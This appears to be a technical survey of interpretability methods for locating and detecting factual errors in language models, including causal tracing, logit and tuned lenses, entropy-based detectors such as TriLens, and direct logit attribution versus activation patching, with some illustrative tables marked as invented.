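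But the causal test only compares averages for the two groups that the 1% cutoff creates, so it doesn't confirm the cause of each error. Adding noise to "Barack Obama" may also weaken the association with "Chicago" so much that "Honolulu" becomes more probable, even if the model has retrieved nothing new about his birthplace. Swapping activations with such a run can show which blocks support the false answer without showing where correct recall failed.

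The study also provides little evidence about confident errors. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but their averages show the opposite, with an output entropy of 4.54 for enrichment failures and 4.76 for extraction failures. Both values are high. Even if they are in bits, 4.54 is equivalent to an even spread over about 23 tokens, so on average, output probability would not have marked these answers as safe.

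Later work supports part of this account. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that models encode but fail to recall, which is consistent with extraction failures making up a large share of errors. The steering results in HACK also suggest that errors made when the model has the relevant knowledge differ internally from errors made when it doesn't.

The assignment to particular layers is less certain, because Choe and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen-based models and Hochman and colleagues found scattered sets of layers. The boundary between lower MLP blocks and upper attention comes from three older models and may not hold for newer ones.

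### The attractor account

*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) offers a more ambitious explanation for why confidence fails. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from any nearby starting point, and the region around it is its basin. In this theory, each learned fact forms a basin in the space of hidden states, and the model recalls the fact when its hidden state settles there. If the model never learned the fact, it has no matching basin and the state drifts. The output layer only converts the final state into logits, so it can give one token a large lead whether the state is near a stored fact or far from all of them.

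To test this, they taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct invented facts that linked 1,600 labels to five-digit codes. They stored the facts with adapters, small sets of trainable weights that leave the original weights unchanged. For each known label, they averaged the final-layer state over several wordings of the question to get a centre $m_i$. They then measured how far the state $h(x)$ for a new question lay from the nearest centre:

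$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert_2$$

This distance, called the margin, separated correct recall from invented codes with an AUROC of 0.993. Output entropy also ranked most cases well, with an AUROC of 0.968. But about 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy, so an entropy cutoff strict enough to catch every false answer would also reject 99.5% of the correct ones. A margin cutoff could catch every false answer without rejecting any correct ones.

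With varied training prompts, adapters in the MLP blocks alone let the model recall every code, whatever the wording. Adapters that changed only the attention patterns gave 12% recall. This is causal evidence that MLP blocks play a central role in storing these facts.

Liang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 1.000 on 196 real questions about capitals, languages and continents, with no adapter. They computed the centres from the 149 questions the model answered correctly and included those questions in the test, so every correct answer had a nearby centre that it helped define. Centres from capital questions gave an AUROC of 0.17 on languages and 0.53 on continents. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that the method would work on new facts.

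The name "attractor" also implies more than these distances can show, since correct answers could form tight clusters without drawing in other states. A test of attraction would have to push a state away from the centre and show that later processing brings it back. The clusters themselves also depend on training. When the model learned all 1,600 codes through a single question template with MLP adapters, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.43.

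The claim that confident errors increase with model size is better supported, at least within one model family. On TriviaQA, wrong answers with an output entropy below 0.1 made up 0.3% of all errors for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 21.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. The larger model made far fewer errors overall, but it was confidently wrong on about one question in 15, compared with about one in 400 for the smaller model. Size isn't the only factor, since the share was 20.2% for Mistral-7B and only 6.4% for the larger Falcon3-10B.

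Liang and colleagues explain this growth through the lead of the top logit over the second. Very low entropy requires a lead of at least some value $\Delta^*$, usually about 5. If leads on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean $\bar\Delta$, the share of confident errors is

$$C \approx e^{-\Delta^*/\bar\Delta}$$

For the 14-billion-parameter model, $\Delta^*$ is 4.75 and $\bar\Delta$ is 3.01, which predicts 21%, close to the measured share. For the smallest model, the prediction is 0.2%. The formula fits 21 combinations of model and dataset reasonably well, but it uses only logits, so the fit is not evidence for basins.

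In the most relevant experiment on retrieval errors, the model had memorised a code but the prompt gave a different one. The model started with the memorised first digit in about 77% of cases, but by the fifth digit its accuracy had fallen almost to chance. Output entropy stayed flat, so output confidence did not reveal the errors, even though the weights contained the fact. The margin also detected them poorly, with an AUROC below 0.75, because the state was usually closest to the correct label's centre even when the answer was wrong. The margin works best for facts the model never learned, and errors on those facts are not retrieval errors.

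### Signals that appear after the answer

Some information about errors arises only once the model has finished answering. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions, state its confidence, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. They trained probes on the activations at the line break directly after the first answer, where the model can process the whole answer but hasn't yet reached the instruction to check it.

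Log-probability predicted fairly well whether the answer was true, with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 for stated confidence. Among the wrong answers, however, it predicted which errors the model would recognise no better than chance (0.48), compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.96 for a probe at layer 30 of 62. The hidden state therefore contains an assessment of the answer that its log-probability doesn't reflect.

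In this assessment, Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers, so a probe that predicts its verdict will tend to pass those errors too. A harder test was to predict whether the model's revised answer would be right. Across 856 wrong answers that Gemma revised, the combined output signals did no better than chance, while the probe scored 0.61. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the output signals scored 0.57 and the probe 0.77. The activations therefore carry some information about whether the model can find the right fact, though in Gemma this information is weak.

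Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, which nearly abolished the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability, and restoring the last answer token in layer 15 brought back all of it. Removing the line-break activation alone had no effect, because the last answer token carried much of the same information.

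All of this concerns how a model evaluates an answer it has already given. The probe reads a middle layer, but at a position after the answer, so the activity it detects can't have caused the original error.

### What would show that an error began in the middle layers

A probe that predicts errors better than output probability shows that the activations contain information the output score lacks. That information may have entered the network well before the probed layer. For example, the model is more likely to make an error when a question names an obscure person, and every later layer can carry the information that the name is obscure. A probe on layer 15 could then predict errors better than output probability even if the model had never stored the fact.

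Kazei tested for this by comparing probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. The hidden state improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, but by 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on two other datasets. In the diffusion study, output confidence had an AUROC of 0.58, a probe that used only the prompt had 0.65, and one that used the answer had 0.72, so about half of the improvement over confidence was available before the model had written anything.

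Information can also be present without affecting the output. Kumaran and colleagues could predict the model's verdict from activations at positions shortly after the line break, but restoring the activations there recovered none of the model's ability to detect errors. Yadav and colleagues shifted LLaDA's activations in the direction their probe associated with correct answers. This slightly lowered the probability of the answer the model had given, but didn't make the true answer more likely or improve accuracy when the model regenerated its answers.

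An intervention that changes the answer may not reveal the source of the error. Kazei found a direction in the last layers of Qwen3-1.7B that turned most false answers into the opening words of a refusal. About a third of these continued as real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, led to real refusals at the same rate. The intervention changed how the response began, but this doesn't show that the false answer originated in those layers.

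A causal demonstration would need a confident error on a question whose answer the model demonstrably stores, and a matching run in which it answers correctly. Researchers would copy the output of one middle-layer block from the correct run into the failed one and check whether the right answer becomes more probable than the false one. Copying in the other direction should produce the error. Copying from other layers, or from runs on unrelated questions, should have much less effect.

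Restoring the right answer would still not be enough to show where the error began. Near the end of the network, the residual stream at the last position contains the result of the whole computation, so copying it from the correct run will nearly always repair the answer. To show that the error began in a middle layer, researchers need evidence that the failed run was sound up to that point. For example, the subject's vector might contain "Honolulu" in both runs, while attention in layer 18 carries it to the last position only in the correct run. Since recall can use backup sets of layers, researchers may also have to change several blocks together before the effect appears.

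The questions that Simhi and colleagues collected would be a good starting point, because the model answers each one correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. But the two prompts should differ as little as possible. If one of them puts the question to Bob, a swap could improve the answer by stopping the model from imitating a weak student. Two plain wordings of the same question would make a cleaner test.

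## Logit-lens profiles: reading the answer at every layer

Researchers need to read the middle layers to find out whether an error began there. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream at every layer.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The reading at layer $l$ is

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

which is the model's output formula with $h_l$ in place of the final state $h_L$. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. In GPT-2 the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final output, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. At the last layer, the reading is the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words they have been told to avoid, checks this for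 every prompt, which is an easy way to catch a faulty implementation.

At earlier layers, the formula leaves out the updates that the remaining layers would add, which can distort the reading. If later layers add much the same vector on every prompt, the output step may depend on that vector. Layers may also represent the same information along different directions, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

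Their tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$p_l^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

The vector stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the layer's representation into the form the output step uses. Belrose and colleagues fitted both on about 65 million tokens of ordinary text so that the reading matched the model's final output as closely as possible. The fitting requires no truth labels because its target is the model's own prediction.

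The correction makes a large difference in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain lens systematically favours some tokens, and at most layers its average predictions differ from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens was much less biased. Belrose and colleagues also removed directions from the model's hidden states, and found that those that most affected the tuned lens's readings tended to matter for the model's output too.

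Training the lens also changes what its readings mean. A tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer from the state at layer $l$. An early layer may contain enough information to predict the answer before the model has computed it, so the tuned lens can show an answer many layers before the plain lens does.

### What a profile records

Researchers usually take a profile at the last token position before the answer. Detectors reduce it to a few features:

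- the probability and rank of the answer at each layer
- the entropy of each reading
- the layer at which the answer first leads, or from which it leads for good
- the size of the answer's largest rise and the layer where it happens

Yu and colleagues' 1% cutoff was based on a rank of this kind.

The profile below is invented. It follows three candidate words through a 32-layer model and assumes that no other word matters.

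| Layer | Word A | Word B | Word C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Word A ranks second at layer 16 and first by layer 24, after its probability rises by 0.35. Entropy falls from 1.10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), when the words are equally likely, to 0.39 at the final layer.

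If word A is "Honolulu" and word B is "Chicago", the model has answered the question about Obama correctly. If we swap the two labels, the answer is false, but every number in the table stays the same. An entropy profile therefore shows how the model's uncertainty changes across layers, but not whether its answer is true. It can help detect errors only if the profiles of false answers tend to differ from those of true ones.

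### Do correct answers rise more sharply?

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, an early study by Jiang, Qi and colleagues, found such a difference by comparing two plain wordings of the same question. They wrote over 30,000 prompts, several for each fact, and looked for facts that Llama2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

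They then followed the first token of each answer through the 32 layers. On average, the probability of a correct answer rose sharply around layer 20 and stayed high, while the probability of a wrong answer often did not jump this way. Wrong answers became readable only in the last two layers under the logit lens, but under the tuned lens they already had some probability before layer 20, and in the Barrow example from the first layer.

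The correct answer also ranked first at one or more layers before the output in about 78% of the cases where the model succeeded, compared with 31% of those where it failed. In most failures, then, the lens never ranked the correct answer first before the output. In the rest, it did, but later layers ranked another answer higher.

Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), to tell right answers from wrong ones using the curve of the first answer token. With the curves from both lenses, it classified 88% of answers correctly for the 7B and 13B Llama-2 chat models, 87% for OPT-6.7B and 82% for Pythia-6.9B. Training the SVM requires labelled answers, but it can then classify a new answer without being given the correct one.

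These figures probably overstate how well the method would detect an answer like "Chicago". When Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand, just over half named a wrong entity. About a fifth expressed uncertainty, as in the Barrow example, and the rest were irrelevant. An answer that starts with "not" may have a distinctive curve simply because "not" is a common word that fits many prompts. The test set was also a random fifth of the curves, so different wordings of the same fact could appear in both training and test data. The results compare the two lenses with each other but not with output probability alone, which is the last point on each curve.

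Later work on other tasks found a much smaller difference in timing. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets, some of them in more than one version. The probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layers whether the choice was right or wrong. They also recorded the layer from which the final choice stayed the most probable, and correlated it with error. The correlation was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, so wrong answers tended to settle later, but it exceeded 0.3 in only 27 and never reached 0.5. After the jump, wrong choices had a lower average probability than right ones, but most of that difference could be detected from the output.

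The question format may explain part of the disagreement. In a multiple-choice question, the options are in the prompt and the model only has to pick a letter. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens on four open models and found that the valid letters usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and that later layers then chose among them. To check this without a lens, they copied activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied activations in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so after the transition they had found with the lens. Kim and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out a difference in open factual questions, where the model has to retrieve a name.

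False answers can also settle early outside multiple-choice tests, so a sharp early rise is not a reliable sign that an answer is true. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips that a model described correctly from the audio but wrongly from a caption. In 85% of them, the wrong concept took over before the output layer, typically at about the depth where correct answers first emerge.

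### TriLens: entropy from three places in each layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses only entropy, not the identity of the words, but measures it in more places. It runs the model once on a question together with a complete answer. At each layer it applies the lens to the attention output $a_l$, the MLP output $m_l$ and the residual stream $h_l$, and computes the entropy of each resulting distribution. A model with $L$ layers therefore gives $3L$ entropies: 84 for Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on labelled examples, turns these numbers into a score.

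The entropy of a block's output needs careful interpretation because it is calculated from the words that update would favour by itself, and the model never makes a prediction from that update alone. Normalisation also removes differences in vector length, so a tiny update can have the same entropy as a large one that points the same way.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four question-answering datasets, using 10,000 examples from each, half of them hallucinated. They trained on 80% of the examples and averaged the results over five runs. The table compares TriLens with three alternatives. The output score is the better of perplexity and length-normalised entropy in each case. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states. ICR Probe, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, uses one number per layer to describe how the residual stream changes. All values are AUROC.

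| Model and dataset | Output score | SAPLMA | ICR Probe | TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2, SQuAD2.0 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2, HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, HaluEval | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, SQuAD2.0 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
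| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3, HaluEval | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3, SQuAD2.0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

TriLens scored highest in every case except Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA did better. Most of its performance came from the residual-stream entropies, which alone gave an average AUROC of 0.868 over the 12 cases. Adding the attention entropies raised the average to 0.897, adding the MLP entropies instead raised it to 0.893, and using all three gave 0.909. A measure of how much the attention and MLP readings disagreed added almost nothing.

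The gain doesn't come only from giving the classifier more numbers. When Yang and colleagues repeated the residual entropies three times to match the size of the full input, a linear classifier did no better than with one copy. A linear classifier on the full set of entropies still beat ICR Probe in all 12 cases.

The single-layer results show how much of this depends on the middle layers. On TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, the most informative residual entropy came from the last layer in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, and from the second-to-last layer in Gemma-2. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's output. In Llama-3, this entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for perplexity and 0.59 for length-normalised entropy. Most of TriLens's lead over the output scores in Llama-3 could therefore come from a better way of reading the output, probably at different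 token positions. In Qwen2.5, the last layer alone reached only 0.72, so the other readings account for more of the final 0.81.

There are two further reasons for caution. HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 come with their own labelled examples, so on these datasets TriLens was classifying text that the tested model hadn't written, as HALT was in most of its tests. The scores also seem sensitive to the details of training, since the same features and type of classifier averaged 0.87 instead of 0.91 in a set of control experiments.

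### Following chosen words

Entropy doesn't show which words are likely, but a detector can use that information when the possible answers are known in advance. Lee and Yoshinaga did this in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (March 2026, not peer-reviewed). They asked models whether a statement was true and tracked six words through the layers ("True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect"). For each word, they averaged the logits of its variants, such as "true" and "TRUE". This gives six numbers per layer, or 192 across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. By comparison, the model's hidden state at a single layer has 4,096 numbers.

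They trained their classifier on labelled statements from five subject areas and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the share of statements each method classified correctly.

| Model | Model's own verdict | SAPLMA | Logit trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
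| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

The trajectories retained nearly all the information that SAPLMA found in the hidden states. But for the three models that were already about 90% accurate, the trajectories improved on the model's own verdict by only about one percentage point. For the smallest model, whose verdicts were close to guessing, the gain was 23 points. This model's lens readings contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

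The curves also show a bias towards agreement. "True" and similar words tended to rise earlier than the negative words, even for false statements, so an early lead for "True" is weak evidence that the statement is true. When the model's verdict was wrong, the gap between affirmative and negative words was narrower and the losing side's curve varied more. Lee and Yoshinaga present this as hesitation inside the model.

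The method doesn't carry over directly to an open question like where Obama was born, because there is no fixed list of words to track. *TRACE* (2026) uses logit-lens readings to compare supplied candidate answers. A detector for open questions would first have to generate plausible alternatives, and it could miss the correct one.

### Early emergence and stability

If confident answers settle earlier, a detector might measure how early they settle, without a trained classifier. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) starts from this idea. It reports that, under the logit lens, named entities and common phrases often emerged in early layers and stayed in place, while less certain tokens became clear only near the final layer. In its example about Puerto Rico, "Rico" leads from an early layer, but this doesn't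 show that the model knows the history, since "Rico" is an easy guess after "Puerto" whether the sentence is true or false.

Bu and colleagues found the lens readings for individual tokens too noisy to score. They turned instead to the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the final one, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$s_l = \frac{h_l \cdot h_L}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_L\rVert}$$

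The detector finds the layer $\tau$ where this curve bends most sharply. The stability score is one minus the variance of $s_l$ up to that layer, and the convergence score is the average slope after it. The detector adds the two scores with equal weights, then combines the results across the answer's tokens, weighted by attention.

On four question-answering datasets, the method had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84 for models of one to eight billion parameters. It beat semantic entropy in every case, for example by 0.84 to 0.75 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions. It finished some tests in about an hour that took a sampling-based method 25 hours. It doesn't require labelled answers, though users could use them to tune the balance between the two scores. Users do need a sample of data to choose which attention weights to use.

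The explanation for these results is less convincing. Since $s_L$ is always 1, the convergence score simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{l=\tau+1}^{L}(s_l-s_{l-1}) = \frac{1-s_\tau}{L-\tau}$$

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, one token's similarity curve bends at layer 20, where the similarity is 0.9, and another's bends at layer 28, where it is 0.5. Their convergence scores are 0.008 and 0.125. The token that settled later therefore gets the better score, although Bu and colleagues associate early settling with confidence.

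Neither score works well alone. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CoQA, the stability score had an AUROC of 0.51 and the convergence score 0.47, but the two combined reached 0.77. Bu and colleagues conclude that the scores are complementary. Two nearly random scores can combine this well only if their errors largely cancel, so the result needs independent replication.

### Which methods need labels

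Computing a profile requires access to the activations but no labels, and fitting a tuned lens requires only text. A classifier needs labels to learn which profiles indicate an error. The SVM, TriLens and the semantic logit trajectories all depend on them.

Labels from one dataset can help on another. When Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on one of their four datasets and tested it on another, its AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.91 on the dataset it was trained on. All four datasets contain short-answer English questions, so the result is weak evidence about long responses. Moving TriLens to another model is harder because the number of entropies changes with the number of layers.

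### Where the readings mislead

Early layers may not represent information in a form that the output matrix can read. In one GPT-Neo-2.7B example from Belrose and colleagues, the plain lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), which tested models that process sound and video as well as text, found almost no signal from the plain lens at any layer in three models. Probes trained on the same models' activations could still detect whether the input was misleading, with 83% to 99% accuracy.

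The tuned lens reduces this problem, but its early readings also contain little information about the answer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. A detector can still use such readings, but they may not reflect uncertainty about a fact. In TriLens, the most informative residual entropy for Gemma-2 came from the second layer on HaluEval and the third on SQuAD2.0, before the model could have done much to recall an answer.

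The logit lens can also show only what tokens can express. A hidden state might record that a name is unfamiliar, but no single token stands for this, so the top candidates may not reveal it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information a model relies on later may never rank highly under the lens, while a token that leads at layer 10 may be overwritten. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described are an extreme case, because they write along directions that the output matrix maps nearly to zero. Even a clear reading doesn't show that the model used the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, therefore describes the logit lens as correlational rather than causal.

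An answer with several tokens has a profile for each token, so a method must specify which to use. Jiang and colleagues used the first token, which works for "Chicago" but can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" if both begin with the token "New". Using every token is also a problem, because profiles differ between tokens even when the answer is right. Gupta and colleagues found that when models correctly recalled facts such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the later ones. In ordinary text, function words and punctuation settled earliest on average. An average over the whole answer would therefore depend partly on its length and wording. *TRACE* compares candidates by a length-adjusted score at each layer, but this score still mixes the token that selects the answer with those that complete it.

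No single layer is the best to read. The table shows the layers where residual entropy alone best separated right from wrong answers in Yang and colleagues' tests, with the AUROC in brackets. Layers are numbered from 1.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 (28 layers) | Llama-3 (32 layers) | Gemma-2 (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 22 (0.63) | 11 (0.73) | 2 (0.70) |
| SQuAD2.0 | 5 (0.73) | 12 (0.75) | 3 (0.75) |
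| HotpotQA | 28 (0.76) | 32 (0.86) | 41 (0.79) |
| TriviaQA | 28 (0.72) | 32 (0.83) | 41 (0.80) |

The best layer for Llama-3 moves from layer 11 to layer 32 between datasets, and on HaluEval the best layer ranges from 2 in Gemma-2 to 22 in Qwen2.5. Someone who chose a layer on one dataset could easily miss the signal on another. Using the whole profile avoids choosing a single layer, but the classifier then has to learn from labelled answers which layers matter.

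## Layer attribution: finding which layers wrote the answer

A logit-lens profile shows how highly the answer scores after each layer, but it doesn't separate the attention block's contribution from the MLP's or show how much either added to the final score. Layer attribution divides that score among the blocks.

### Splitting a logit into one term per block

Because the final residual stream is a sum, each word's logit would split neatly into one term per block if the model multiplied the stream directly by the output matrix. The final normalisation complicates this because it divides the sum by its size $\sigma$, which depends on all the blocks together. Direct logit attribution takes the value of $\sigma$ from the actual run and treats it as a constant. Let $w_t$ be the row of the output matrix for token $t$, with the normalisation's learned weights multiplied in. Leaving out constant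 terms,

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[w_t\cdot h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(w_t\cdot a_l + w_t\cdot m_l\big)\Big]$$

Since only differences between logits matter, it is usually more informative to split the lead of one word over another. With $d = w_{\text{Chicago}} - w_{\text{Honolulu}}$,

$$z_{\text{Chicago}} - z_{\text{Honolulu}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[d\cdot h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(d\cdot a_l + d\cdot m_l\big)\Big]$$

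The numbers below are invented. They split the lead of "Chicago" in a 32-layer model that answers the question about Obama's birthplace incorrectly.

| Part of the model | Contribution to the lead of "Chicago" |
|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.0 |
| Attention, layer 16 | -1.2 |
| MLP, layer 20 | -0.5 |
| Attention, layer 22 | +0.4 |
| MLP, layer 27 | +3.1 |
| All other blocks | -0.3 |
| Total | +1.5 |

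If we ignore all other words, a lead of 1.5 gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.82. Without the term from the MLP in layer 27, the total would be -1.6, and "Honolulu" would have a probability of 0.83. The split therefore shows which block pushed "Chicago" ahead, but it doesn't show that "Chicago" is false, because an MLP that supplied a correct birthplace could have an equally large term.

Adding up the terms up to a given layer gives nearly the same result as the logit lens at that layer. The only difference is that the lens divides by the vector's size at that layer instead of its final size. Direct attribution misses the effect of entropy neurons because it holds $\sigma$ constant.

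### Direct and indirect effects

A block can influence the answer directly, through the update it adds to the final sum, and indirectly, because that update changes the outputs of later blocks. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, give an example where the two effects conflict. They prompted GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32, and the model gave such numbers 81.7 percentage points more probability than the rest. Several attention heads in the middle layers carry the start year to the final position. Hanna and colleagues applied the output matrix to the outputs of two such heads and found that they mainly promoted the start year itself, which in this sentence is "32" and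 not a valid answer. The last four MLPs need the start year to promote the years after it, so these heads help the model answer correctly, even though direct attribution would suggest that they push it towards a mistake.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to separate the routes. They ran the model on a second sentence in which the start year ended in "01", then took one block's output from that run and fed it to only some of the later parts of the network. For example, they could send the altered output of MLP 10 straight to the logits while MLP 11 still received the original. The last four MLPs and one attention head had the largest direct effects.

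The logit lens results were consistent with this, since the outputs of two of these MLPs raised the scores of the years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues' circuit also kept 89.5% of the model's performance when the rest of the network received the "01" sentence.

This agreement is what one would expect, because both methods looked at the direct route. If we replace an MLP's output $m_l$ with $m'_l$, keep every later block's output as it was and hold $\sigma$ constant, the lead changes by

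$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,d\cdot(m'_l - m_l)$$

which is the difference between the MLP's attribution terms in the two runs. Activation patching, which copies a block's output from one run into another, lets the later blocks recompute their outputs, so it measures the total effect. The indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect.

Copying a block's output from a failed run into a correct one tests whether the right answer depends on that block, and copying in the other direction tests whether the block is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also ablate the block by replacing its output with zeros, but later layers may never have received such an input in training.

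Gradient-times-activation is a cheaper way to estimate the effects of many blocks. The gradient $g_l$ of a score $s$ shows how the score would respond to a small change in the residual stream after layer $l$. An MLP's contribution is then

$$A_l = g_l\cdot m_l, \qquad g_l = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_l}$$

The gradient passes back through the later blocks, so the estimate includes indirect effects. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev et al., 2025) uses the method and explains that multiplying a block's output by $1+\delta$ should change the score by about $\delta A_l$. The approximation is good for small $\delta$ but can be far off for $\delta = -1$, which corresponds to removing the block.

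The methods differ greatly in cost. The table counts the passes needed to test all 64 blocks of a 32-layer model.

| Method | What it measures | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Direct effect | One forward |
| Gradient-times-activation | Estimate of the total effect | One forward, one backward |
| Activation patching | Total effect of a replacement | 64 forward, plus the original runs |

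### When attribution and patching disagree

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution with patching on two reward models of about eight billion parameters. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score for the response instead of generating text. Developers use these scores to train other models. The score comes from the final residual stream, so it splits into one term per block, much as a logit does.

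Nadaf used pairs of responses where people had preferred one to the other. For each model and each of the three categories he lists, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs. He then took one pair from each category and patched every block. The table shows the three highest-ranked blocks for a helpfulness pair scored by the Skywork model. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

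| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31 (5.60) | MLP, layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30 (1.90) | MLP, layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29 (0.91) | Attention, layer 0 (6.09) |

The late MLPs that led the attribution ranking had almost no effect under patching. Across all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between attribution and patching averaged -0.26 for Skywork and -0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, so their exact values mean little, but no pair had a correlation above 0.13. On one data-centre GPU, attribution took about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all the blocks took about 30 minutes.

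Nadaf attributes the disagreement to compensation, in which other paths make up for a change in a late MLP's output. In the invented example about Obama, suppose we remove the MLP in layer 27, which added 3.1 to the lead of "Chicago". A block in layer 30 that had added nothing, because "Chicago" was already ahead, now adds 2.5. The lead falls by only 0.6, from 1.5 to 0.9, and "Chicago" still has a probability of 0.71.

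Both methods would be misleading here. Ablation would make the MLP in layer 27 look unimportant, although it pushed the model toward the answer in the normal run. Attribution would make it look as if removing this MLP would correct the answer, and would assign no contribution to the backup in layer 30. Later blocks can also routinely cancel part of what an earlier block adds. Attribution then shows two large terms of opposite sign, even though the earlier block has little overall effect.

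Compensation is a realistic concern for factual recall because Hochman and colleagues found backup sets of layers. Researchers can look for it by holding the later blocks' outputs fixed, which isolates the direct effect.

However, compensation can't explain Nadaf's result for the last MLP, because no block comes after it. Apart from the effect of normalisation, replacing its output should change the score by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. If the change is close to zero, the MLP probably contributes about the same amount to both. A large contribution to one response would then do little to explain why the model prefers that response. Attribution should therefore compare two responses or two candidate words, as in the sum for "Chicago" and "Honolulu".

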